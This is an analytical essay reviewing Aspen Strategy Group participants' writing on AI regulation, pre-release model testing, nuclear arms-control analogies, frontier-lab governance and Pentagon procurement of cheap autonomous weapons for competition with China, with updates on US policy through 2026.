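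Kissinger could be right about how states behave, and Bengio about what happens if they behave that way. Even then, a country with a long enough lead may be able to use part of it to work on safety. Joseph Nye reported that the experts in Aspen put China a year or two behind, but he called the situation volatile.

### What nuclear weapons can teach

Allison also observes that people in the 1940s and 1950s were just as confused about nuclear weapons. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, suggested sharing America's monopoly with the Soviet Union and Britain. A decade after Hiroshima, Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell urged governments to abolish war.

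Allison's fourth observation is that deadly enemies still found common interests. Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. Each also wanted the other's leaders to keep tight control of their weapons, for instance with electronic locks that only the president could release. Allison thinks this is reason enough for America and China to look for common interests in AI. His sixth observation, meant to encourage, is that the world had gone 78 years without a great-power war or the use of a nuclear weapon in war. It also had nine nuclear states, whereas John F. Kennedy had expected 25 to 30 by the 1970s.

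Nye draws on the same history in a column that the Oman Observer ran as *Artificial intelligence and national security* (2024). He cites the 1968 non-proliferation treaty, international inspections and a 1978 agreement among suppliers to limit exports of the most sensitive equipment and know-how. He says these suggest "some paths for AI", but he reports little optimism in Aspen about arms control. Allison likewise says many strategists consider talking to China about the risks a "fool's errand", so his own view was probably not the common one.

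Nye, who co-chaired the group, wrote that if the 2024 workshop had one major conclusion, it was that governments "need to pick up their pace". This is the closest thing to a public conclusion from the workshop, but it is one man's summary and doesn't specify what governments should do faster.

The comparison with nuclear treaties is weakest on inspection. Bengio says those treaties became possible only once countries could check compliance, and no reliable way to do that exists for AI. Clark's 2018 plan for verified agreements also lacked one. Bengio proposes building monitoring into the chips, which might work because the supply chain has a few narrow bottlenecks. It would work less well if China learned to make comparable chips, and the monitoring technology does not exist yet. He wants governments to start developing it now because a treaty would do little without it.

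### Who should run the most advanced laboratories?

Allison observes that governments invented and owned nuclear weapons, while private companies own the leading AI systems and employ the people who understand them. Bengio thinks this should change. He thinks regulation may be too weak and outright nationalisation is unlikely, so he suggests a possible partnership in which companies do frontier work inside a secure government programme and sell safe products from it.

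He cites a *Washington Post* column for this idea, David Ignatius's *No Manhattan Project for AI, but Maybe a Los Alamos* (6 September 2024). Los Alamos was the laboratory where scientists designed the atomic bomb for the wartime Manhattan Project. Poneman (2024), in *Putting [the Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, makes a related case for the Energy Department, which owns Los Alamos today. He thinks the department's new AI initiative could help develop the technology and guard against misuse.

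*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) reports that a congressional advisory commission on China called for a Manhattan Project-style AGI programme in November 2024. Chessen and Martell thought that plan too narrow and proposed something closer to the Apollo moon programme. Bengio's warning about racing applies to either programme if the aim is to build AGI first.

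Allison calls nationalisation "sheer fantasy". He argues that Americans trust their government far less than they did after the Second World War, and that politicians depend on money from the people and companies they would have to take on. Unless there is a catastrophe, he expects Washington to have no more success in limiting AI than it had with social media.

Bengio is also wary of leaving one government in charge. He would like a network of non-profit laboratories in several countries, under multilateral rules, so that no person, company or state could use ASI alone. He gives the physics laboratory CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency as examples. Governments set up and run both, although he calls them non-governmental, and his laboratories would also need governments to agree.

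His remaining remedy is large and urgent investment in AI with safety guarantees that would still hold for AGI and ASI, preferably by non-profit organisations. He considers ways of evaluating risks safe to share with the world, but admits that some safety research also makes AI more capable and that sharing it would increase all four threats.

### Test before release, or step in after harm?

Anja Manuel, the group's executive director, also argues for mandatory safety testing of the largest AI models in the Financial Times article *It's time for limited, mandatory testing for AI*. She compares it to drug regulation, writing that thousands of people died from unsafe medicines in the nineteenth century and governments gradually introduced drug laws and regulators. She accepts that a "Food and Drug Administration for AI" may be a blunt metaphor.

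The drug-trial metaphor is a rough one, because a trial tests a fixed product for a stated use, whereas people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model after its release. But Manuel's proposal is narrower than the metaphor. Testers looking for severe security risks need to know whether a model can do a short list of dangerous things, which is more manageable than proving it safe for everything.

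In *AI's Promise for Security and Prosperity*, Walker (2024), Google's president of global affairs, puts more weight on the benefits that would be lost to slow rules, such as faster drug discovery and new materials. He also expects AI to help defend against hackers by finding weaknesses and detecting attacks. He wants government to agree on rules with other democracies, prepare workers for changing jobs and let developers train models on public data unless website owners opt out. He does not ask for subsidies.

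Walker wants banking regulators to oversee AI in banking and drug regulators to oversee it in medicine, with technical help from a centre at an agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He thinks a single AI agency would make as little sense as a "Department of Engines". The existing regulators would regulate what AI systems produce and intervene "where risks and harms happen".

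This works for harms that someone can notice and correct, such as a bank's software turning down good borrowers, but it works badly for Alstott's cases. Nobody can recall a model after its files have spread online, and the first sign of trouble might be an epidemic. Walker would also hold developers responsible mainly for careful development and honest warnings, and make deployers and users responsible for misuse within their control. He is right that developers cannot foresee everything, but the rule would also protect Google. Bengio wants clearer liability for developers because it would give them a reason to invest in safety.

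### Model testing in the United States in late 2026

Testing AI models before release remains voluntary. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, describes the current arrangement, citing the White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Companies can submit unreleased models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and can stop at any time. Sexton thinks CAISI's $15 million budget is far too small. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* lists testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

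The White House finished a voluntary testing framework on 3 August that covers models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration had not disclosed the document, the measures it uses or a starting date. The document was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a model has to do to pass. By November the centre had been renamed to include "Super Intelligence", and its staff had been informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

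Of the workshop proposals, this most resembles Walker's, with a technical centre in the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, and no requirement that developers get a licence before releasing a model. It includes the expert testing that Matheny wanted but does not make it mandatory.

On 12 June, Sexton writes, the government nevertheless issued an export-control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. The administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. Allison had not expected the government to act so forcefully before a catastrophe. Matheny and Alstott wanted the government to be able to block models after a systematic evaluation, but this decision did not follow one.

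Bills in Congress come closer to their proposals. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Auditors would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk, and the commerce secretary could then suspend the model. But Sexton points out that the act wouldn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model was safe enough. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go further and require the Energy Department to approve models before release, which is closer to Manuel's drug-style testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026)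 found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Some of the companies now want more than the law requires. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had asked Congress to require independent testing of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Alstott's threshold, and to give the government power to block dangerous ones. *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*, in Insurance Business, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took the Federal Aviation Administration as a model for AI regulation, as Alstott had. In July, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. Two years earlier, Walker, at DeepMind's parent company, had argued against a single agency for AI.

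## What did participants from 2023 to 2025 say about AI in defence, intelligence and competition with China?

After the 2023 and 2024 workshops, Christian Brose, Douglas Beck and Mark Esper argued that American companies have the technology to deter a war with China, but that the Pentagon buys it too slowly and in quantities too small to matter. Brose and Beck gave the most detailed plans for fixing this, but disagreed about who should do the buying.

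Brose, Beck and Esper each had a professional stake in the debate. Brose's employer, Anduril, sells the kind of weapon he wanted the government to buy. Beck ran the Pentagon office he wanted to expand. Esper was a partner in the investment firm Red Cell Partners, which republished his article on its website.

Their urgency comes from American officials' warnings that Xi Jinping wanted China's forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Beck thought a war was neither imminent nor inevitable, but pointed out that many of the Pentagon's big modernisation projects would deliver nothing until the 2030s.

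### Brose's market for cheap weapons

Brose's *Moneyball Military* (2023) develops the argument he made at the 2018 workshop for cheap autonomous weapons. The title refers to the Oakland A's, a baseball team that won games with the lowest payroll in its league.

Brose thinks extra spending on traditional weapons would come too late. The navy has reportedly estimated that China has 232 times America's shipbuilding capacity. The navy also says it needs 66 attack submarines and has 49. After years of additional funding, American yards still build only slightly more than one a year. War games suggest that in a conflict with China the United States would run out of its most important missiles within weeks.

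Brose blames the Pentagon's budget process, which Robert McNamara introduced in the 1960s. One group of planners decides what weapons the armed forces will need, another fits them into a five-year budget, and a third works out how to buy them. Congress then has to authorise and appropriate the money. This can take a decade. He accepts that the process suits warships, because the next version usually resembles the last, but a drone may be out of date before the money arrives.

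He would therefore keep the old process for ships and fighter jets but buy drones, small satellites, cheap missiles and software separately, as goods that the forces use up and replace every few years. The combatant commands, which run operations in each region, would choose what they needed, whereas the army, navy and air force now control nearly all the buying. Companies would compete by demonstrating working systems to the troops, and a few winners would get large fixed-price contracts for a few years before competing again. The government would pay for finished products and leave most of the development costs to the companies.

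Brose thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars, roughly what America had spent in two years helping Ukraine. He wants Congress to add the money to the defence budget, so the armed forces would not have to give up much else at first.

Brose's comparison between a missile and a car is less convincing. The air force asked for 525 long-range JASSM-ER missiles in a year at $1.35 million each, while one Tesla factory makes 4,000 to 5,000 cars a week at an average cost of $37,000. He doubts that the missile is complex enough to justify costing 36 times as much. But the factory makes some 400 to 500 times as many cars in a year as the air force buys missiles, and volume could explain much of the difference in cost. That supports his call for bigger orders more than his complaint about how contractors work. Making companies pay for their own development would also favour those with wealthy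 investors, including Anduril.

### Beck's plan for the Defense Innovation Unit

As defence secretary, Ash Carter created the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) in 2015 to bring commercial technology into the armed forces. Beck took it over in 2023 after 13 years at Apple. His plan, *DIU 3.0* (Beck, 2024), came out more than six months after the workshop and had the defence secretary's approval, so it is closer to government policy than to a participant's reflections.

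The unit had produced more than 80 prototypes by then, and 52 of them had led to products that the forces used. Beck admits that the forces rarely adopted these widely enough to affect their most important war plans. He also says the technology industry's view that the Pentagon is a bad customer is "largely justified", because companies cannot tell what it wants most or whether a successful trial will lead to a large order.

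The Pentagon has to care what companies think because it no longer pays for much of the world's research. In the foreword to Beck's plan, Richard Fontaine writes that the share of global research and development funded by American defence spending fell from 36 percent in 1960 to 3.1 percent in 2019. Brose puts the recent figure close to 1 percent, though the two may be counting different things.

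Beck's eight-part plan includes placing staff inside the commands that would fight a war, hiring people faster and working with similar offices in allied countries. One of his senior staff was already chief technology officer of a new directorate at the Indo-Pacific Command, which would lead any war over Taiwan. Beck also wants DIU to concentrate on the military's worst gaps instead of taking on every project that has a willing customer.

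Brose wants DIU to bypass the army, navy and air force and deliver directly to the commands. Beck calls the services "engines of scale" and says DIU should work only on what they agree they will want in quantity. His approach gives a new weapon a better chance of getting trained crews and a permanent budget, but it also lets a service block a weapon that threatens one of its favourite programmes, which is what Brose wants to avoid. The two men had appeared together on 19 July 2023, two days before the workshop opened, at *Addressing Today's Threat & Ensuring Tomorrow's Edge* (2023), a public Aspen Security Forum session on getting new weapons to the forces sooner.

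### Ukraine as evidence

Esper's article for Military Times, *America's Future Advantage Depends on Quick Adoption of Advanced Tech* (2024), gives a rare account of the workshop itself. At a panel he co-led there, a former American official, whom he does not name, reported that Ukraine was acquiring well over 50,000 drones a month. Esper found the speed and low cost shocking compared with America's own performance. He writes that Ukraine had destroyed more than 10,000 Russian vehicles, nearly a third of them tanks, and that drones accounted for many of these losses.

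He wants the Pentagon to spend far more on AI and robotics, put all its data in one place, test more aggressively and adopt commercial standards where it can. He also thinks AI will help with dull work such as predicting equipment breakdowns and getting the right supplies to the right place, much as the McKinsey partners Dowdy and Krishnamurthy argued in 2018.

The war in Ukraine is good evidence that an army can buy cheap drones in huge numbers and change their software as the enemy adapts. It is weaker evidence about Taiwan, because small drones that work across a front line cannot cross the Pacific, and longer-range drones are bigger and more expensive. Brose acknowledges that drawing firm lessons is risky while the war continues, and says it has not made tanks or aircraft obsolete.

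David Petraeus went further in April 2026, nearly two years after he and Andy Yakulis wrote *Ukraine's Lessons for the Pentagon* for the 2024 collection. In CBS News' *Ex-CIA director David Petraeus says U.S. needs to learn "whole new concept of warfare" from Ukraine*, he said that some Western countries think it innovative to give 50 drones to an armoured battalion, when they should scrap the battalion and form a drone battalion instead.

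That year's Aspen Strategy Group collection also includes *Deploying AI for Strategic Impact*, which Beck wrote with Radha Plumb, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Steve Bowsher, whose firm In-Q-Tel invests for the intelligence agencies, wrote about innovation in security. Jennifer Ewbank, formerly of the CIA, wrote about the agencies' present and future uses of AI. Like the three main advocates of faster buying, most of these authors worked for the government's buyers or for investors.

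### What happened to Replicator

The best test of the shared argument is Replicator, a programme that deputy defence secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. She promised several thousand "attritable" autonomous systems (cheap enough to lose) within 18 to 24 months. DIU led the work. Beck called it a "moonshot" and wrote in February 2024 that it was on track.

The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised thousands of autonomous systems but had delivered only hundreds by mid-2025, Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan report in a *Foreign Affairs* essay summarised by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya in *Pentagon's Replicator Program Promises Thousands of Autonomous Systems, Delivers Only Hundreds*. They say the Pentagon concentrated on buying hardware and did not work out how formations of autonomous weapons would fight, and that American forces still have no joint doctrine for such formations.

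Brose welcomed Replicator but had warned that it might get only a few hundred million dollars a year, far less than the tens of billions he thought necessary, and that the old budget process had defeated earlier reforms. The shortfall is therefore consistent with his explanation as well as Petraeus's, but their remedies conflict. Brose says nobody knows all the uses forces will find for these weapons, so commanders should buy small numbers now and learn by using them. Petraeus and Flanagan want doctrine, training and organisation to develop alongside the purchases. Ukraine's experience gives some support to both views, since its army learned by using drones in battle but also reorganised itself around them.

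The Pentagon has now requested the kind of funding Brose wanted. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the budget request for the 2027 financial year includes $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, an increase of 24,000 percent, which implies a budget of about $230 million the year before. A second article in Small Wars Journal identifies the recipient as the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Beck will not run any of this spending from DIU, because by October 2025 he had left the unit and rejoined the board of the Center for a New American Security, the think tank that published his plan (CNAS, 2025).

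Petraeus and Flanagan warned in *The Hill* that, with this request, the Pentagon could be about to make a "$55 billion mistake". They support the investment, but say that without trained operators, maintenance and a plan for its use, a drone is just "an asset on a spreadsheet". They draw this lesson from the Predator drone early in the war in Afghanistan. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and even full funding would not show that the Pentagon can spend it well. Judging by Replicator, a clear goal and senior backing are not enough to get thousands of weapons into service in two years.

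### Allies, chips and the 2025 workshop

Brose expects cheap weapons to help allies too, because America could transfer them more easily than fighter jets. In *Allies and Partners in the Indo-Pacific*, Michael Green (2023), who runs the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, describes the obstacles to sharing military technology with Japan, South Korea and Australia. All three were buying or building longer-range missiles with American help, and Australia expected eight or more nuclear-powered submarines from 2040 under AUKUS, its defence agreement with Britain and the United States. But American arms-export rules slow the sharing of technology, and even the boldest proposals in Congress would probably cover only new work, so maintaining and upgrading existing weapons would remain cumbersome. The allies also need to protect secrets better. Green wants Congress to reform the export rules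 and make it easier for Japan and South Korea to join AUKUS's work on advanced technology.

Green also suggests that AI software could link American forces with those of Japan and Australia without a joint command. Neither country will put its forces under one with the United States, as South Korea does. Yet missiles, cyberattacks and China's growing reach have cut the time both governments would have to decide whether to join a war. Australia used to plan on ten years' warning of a threat. In a 2022 exercise, Lockheed Martin tested an AI-enhanced system that connected different weapons and sensors and ranked the options for commanders.

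Green says such software would leave each country in control of its decisions. Formally it would, but if allies all see the same ranked list of targets and have only minutes to act, their ministers may find it hard to choose anything else. The officers Dowdy and Krishnamurthy described similarly tended to defer to the machine.

On chips, Green argues that America cannot hold China back alone. Washington restricted exports of advanced chipmaking technology in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands agreed to take parallel steps in January 2023. Without their help, he writes, the controls would have been ineffective, because Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASML dominate parts of the market. The arrangement was informal, however. Japanese and Korean firms also use profits from selling simpler chips to China to pay for research on advanced ones, so tighter controls could weaken the companies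 that America relies on. Green wants governments to settle the limits in consultation with their technology industries, because otherwise the allies might "begin decoupling from each other".

Participants returned to technological rivalry at the 2025 workshop on China. In *The China Economic Challenge*, Lawrence Summers, a former treasury secretary, sums up the debate about China's economic rise in the phrase "technology trumps tariffs". He thinks new technology, ageing populations and movements of capital matter more than the trade war. He makes four sceptical observations and says he is offering no prescriptions.

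Other contributors to the Aspen Strategy Group collection were more willing to make recommendations. Google's Kent Walker argued that getting Americans to use AI would secure the country's lead, and that it must deploy its inventions as well as make them. His argument extends the complaint about the Pentagon to the whole economy, and wider use of AI would also bring Google customers. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cybersecurity official, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China was winning the cyberwar and that America needed a new strategy of deterrence. Leland Miller argued that a war over supply chains had already replaced the trade war. A country could both promote AI at home, as Walker wanted, and try to deter China, as Neuberger did, but wider use of AI would also give Chinese hackers more systems to attack.

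### Who sets the limits on military AI?

Bonnie Jenkins, then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, wrote *Revitalizing Arms Control* for the 2023 collection. Jenkins (2023) says the workshop was "sober about the prospects of arms control", although participants also stressed its value. She says governments that agree on rules for military AI too early may commit to ones that don't fit how armies come to use it, but if they wait, they may lose the chance to influence it at all. Like Clark and Bengio, she thinks AI is hard to inspect, and she adds that a military version adapted from civilian software may leave none of the "fingerprints" that inspectors look for.

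Jenkins therefore puts more weight on shared norms than on a treaty. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Under it, for example, people who operate military AI systems or approve their use should be properly trained. Her model is America's promise in April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. That December, a United Nations resolution supporting the idea passed by 155 votes to nine.

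The satellite case is easier to verify, though, because the debris from a missile strike stays in orbit where other countries can see it, while they have no such view of whether an army has trained its officers to question a computer's advice. The declaration may still help governments that want to behave carefully, but it gives them little way to detect a government that does not.

Her concern about poorly tested systems also partly conflicts with Esper's advice to deploy some systems "even when one's confidence level is less than 100%", while keeping to the ethical principles he had issued as defence secretary in 2020. Some doubt is unavoidable because no weapon is completely reliable, but Esper does not say how much he would accept, or whether a drone that selects targets should meet a higher standard than software that orders spare parts.

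Companies can set limits too, as Google did when Carter appealed to its staff in 2018. The issue came back in 2026 in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over limits on the military use of AI. Beck had described technology companies as "increasingly ready and eager" to work with the Pentagon, and he, Brose and Esper mostly treated slow and confusing procurement as the obstacle. Faster procurement would not settle a disagreement between the Pentagon and a company over how its product may be used. The competition among several suppliers that Brose proposed would help the Pentagon find another seller, but it would also make it harder for any one company to insist on limits.
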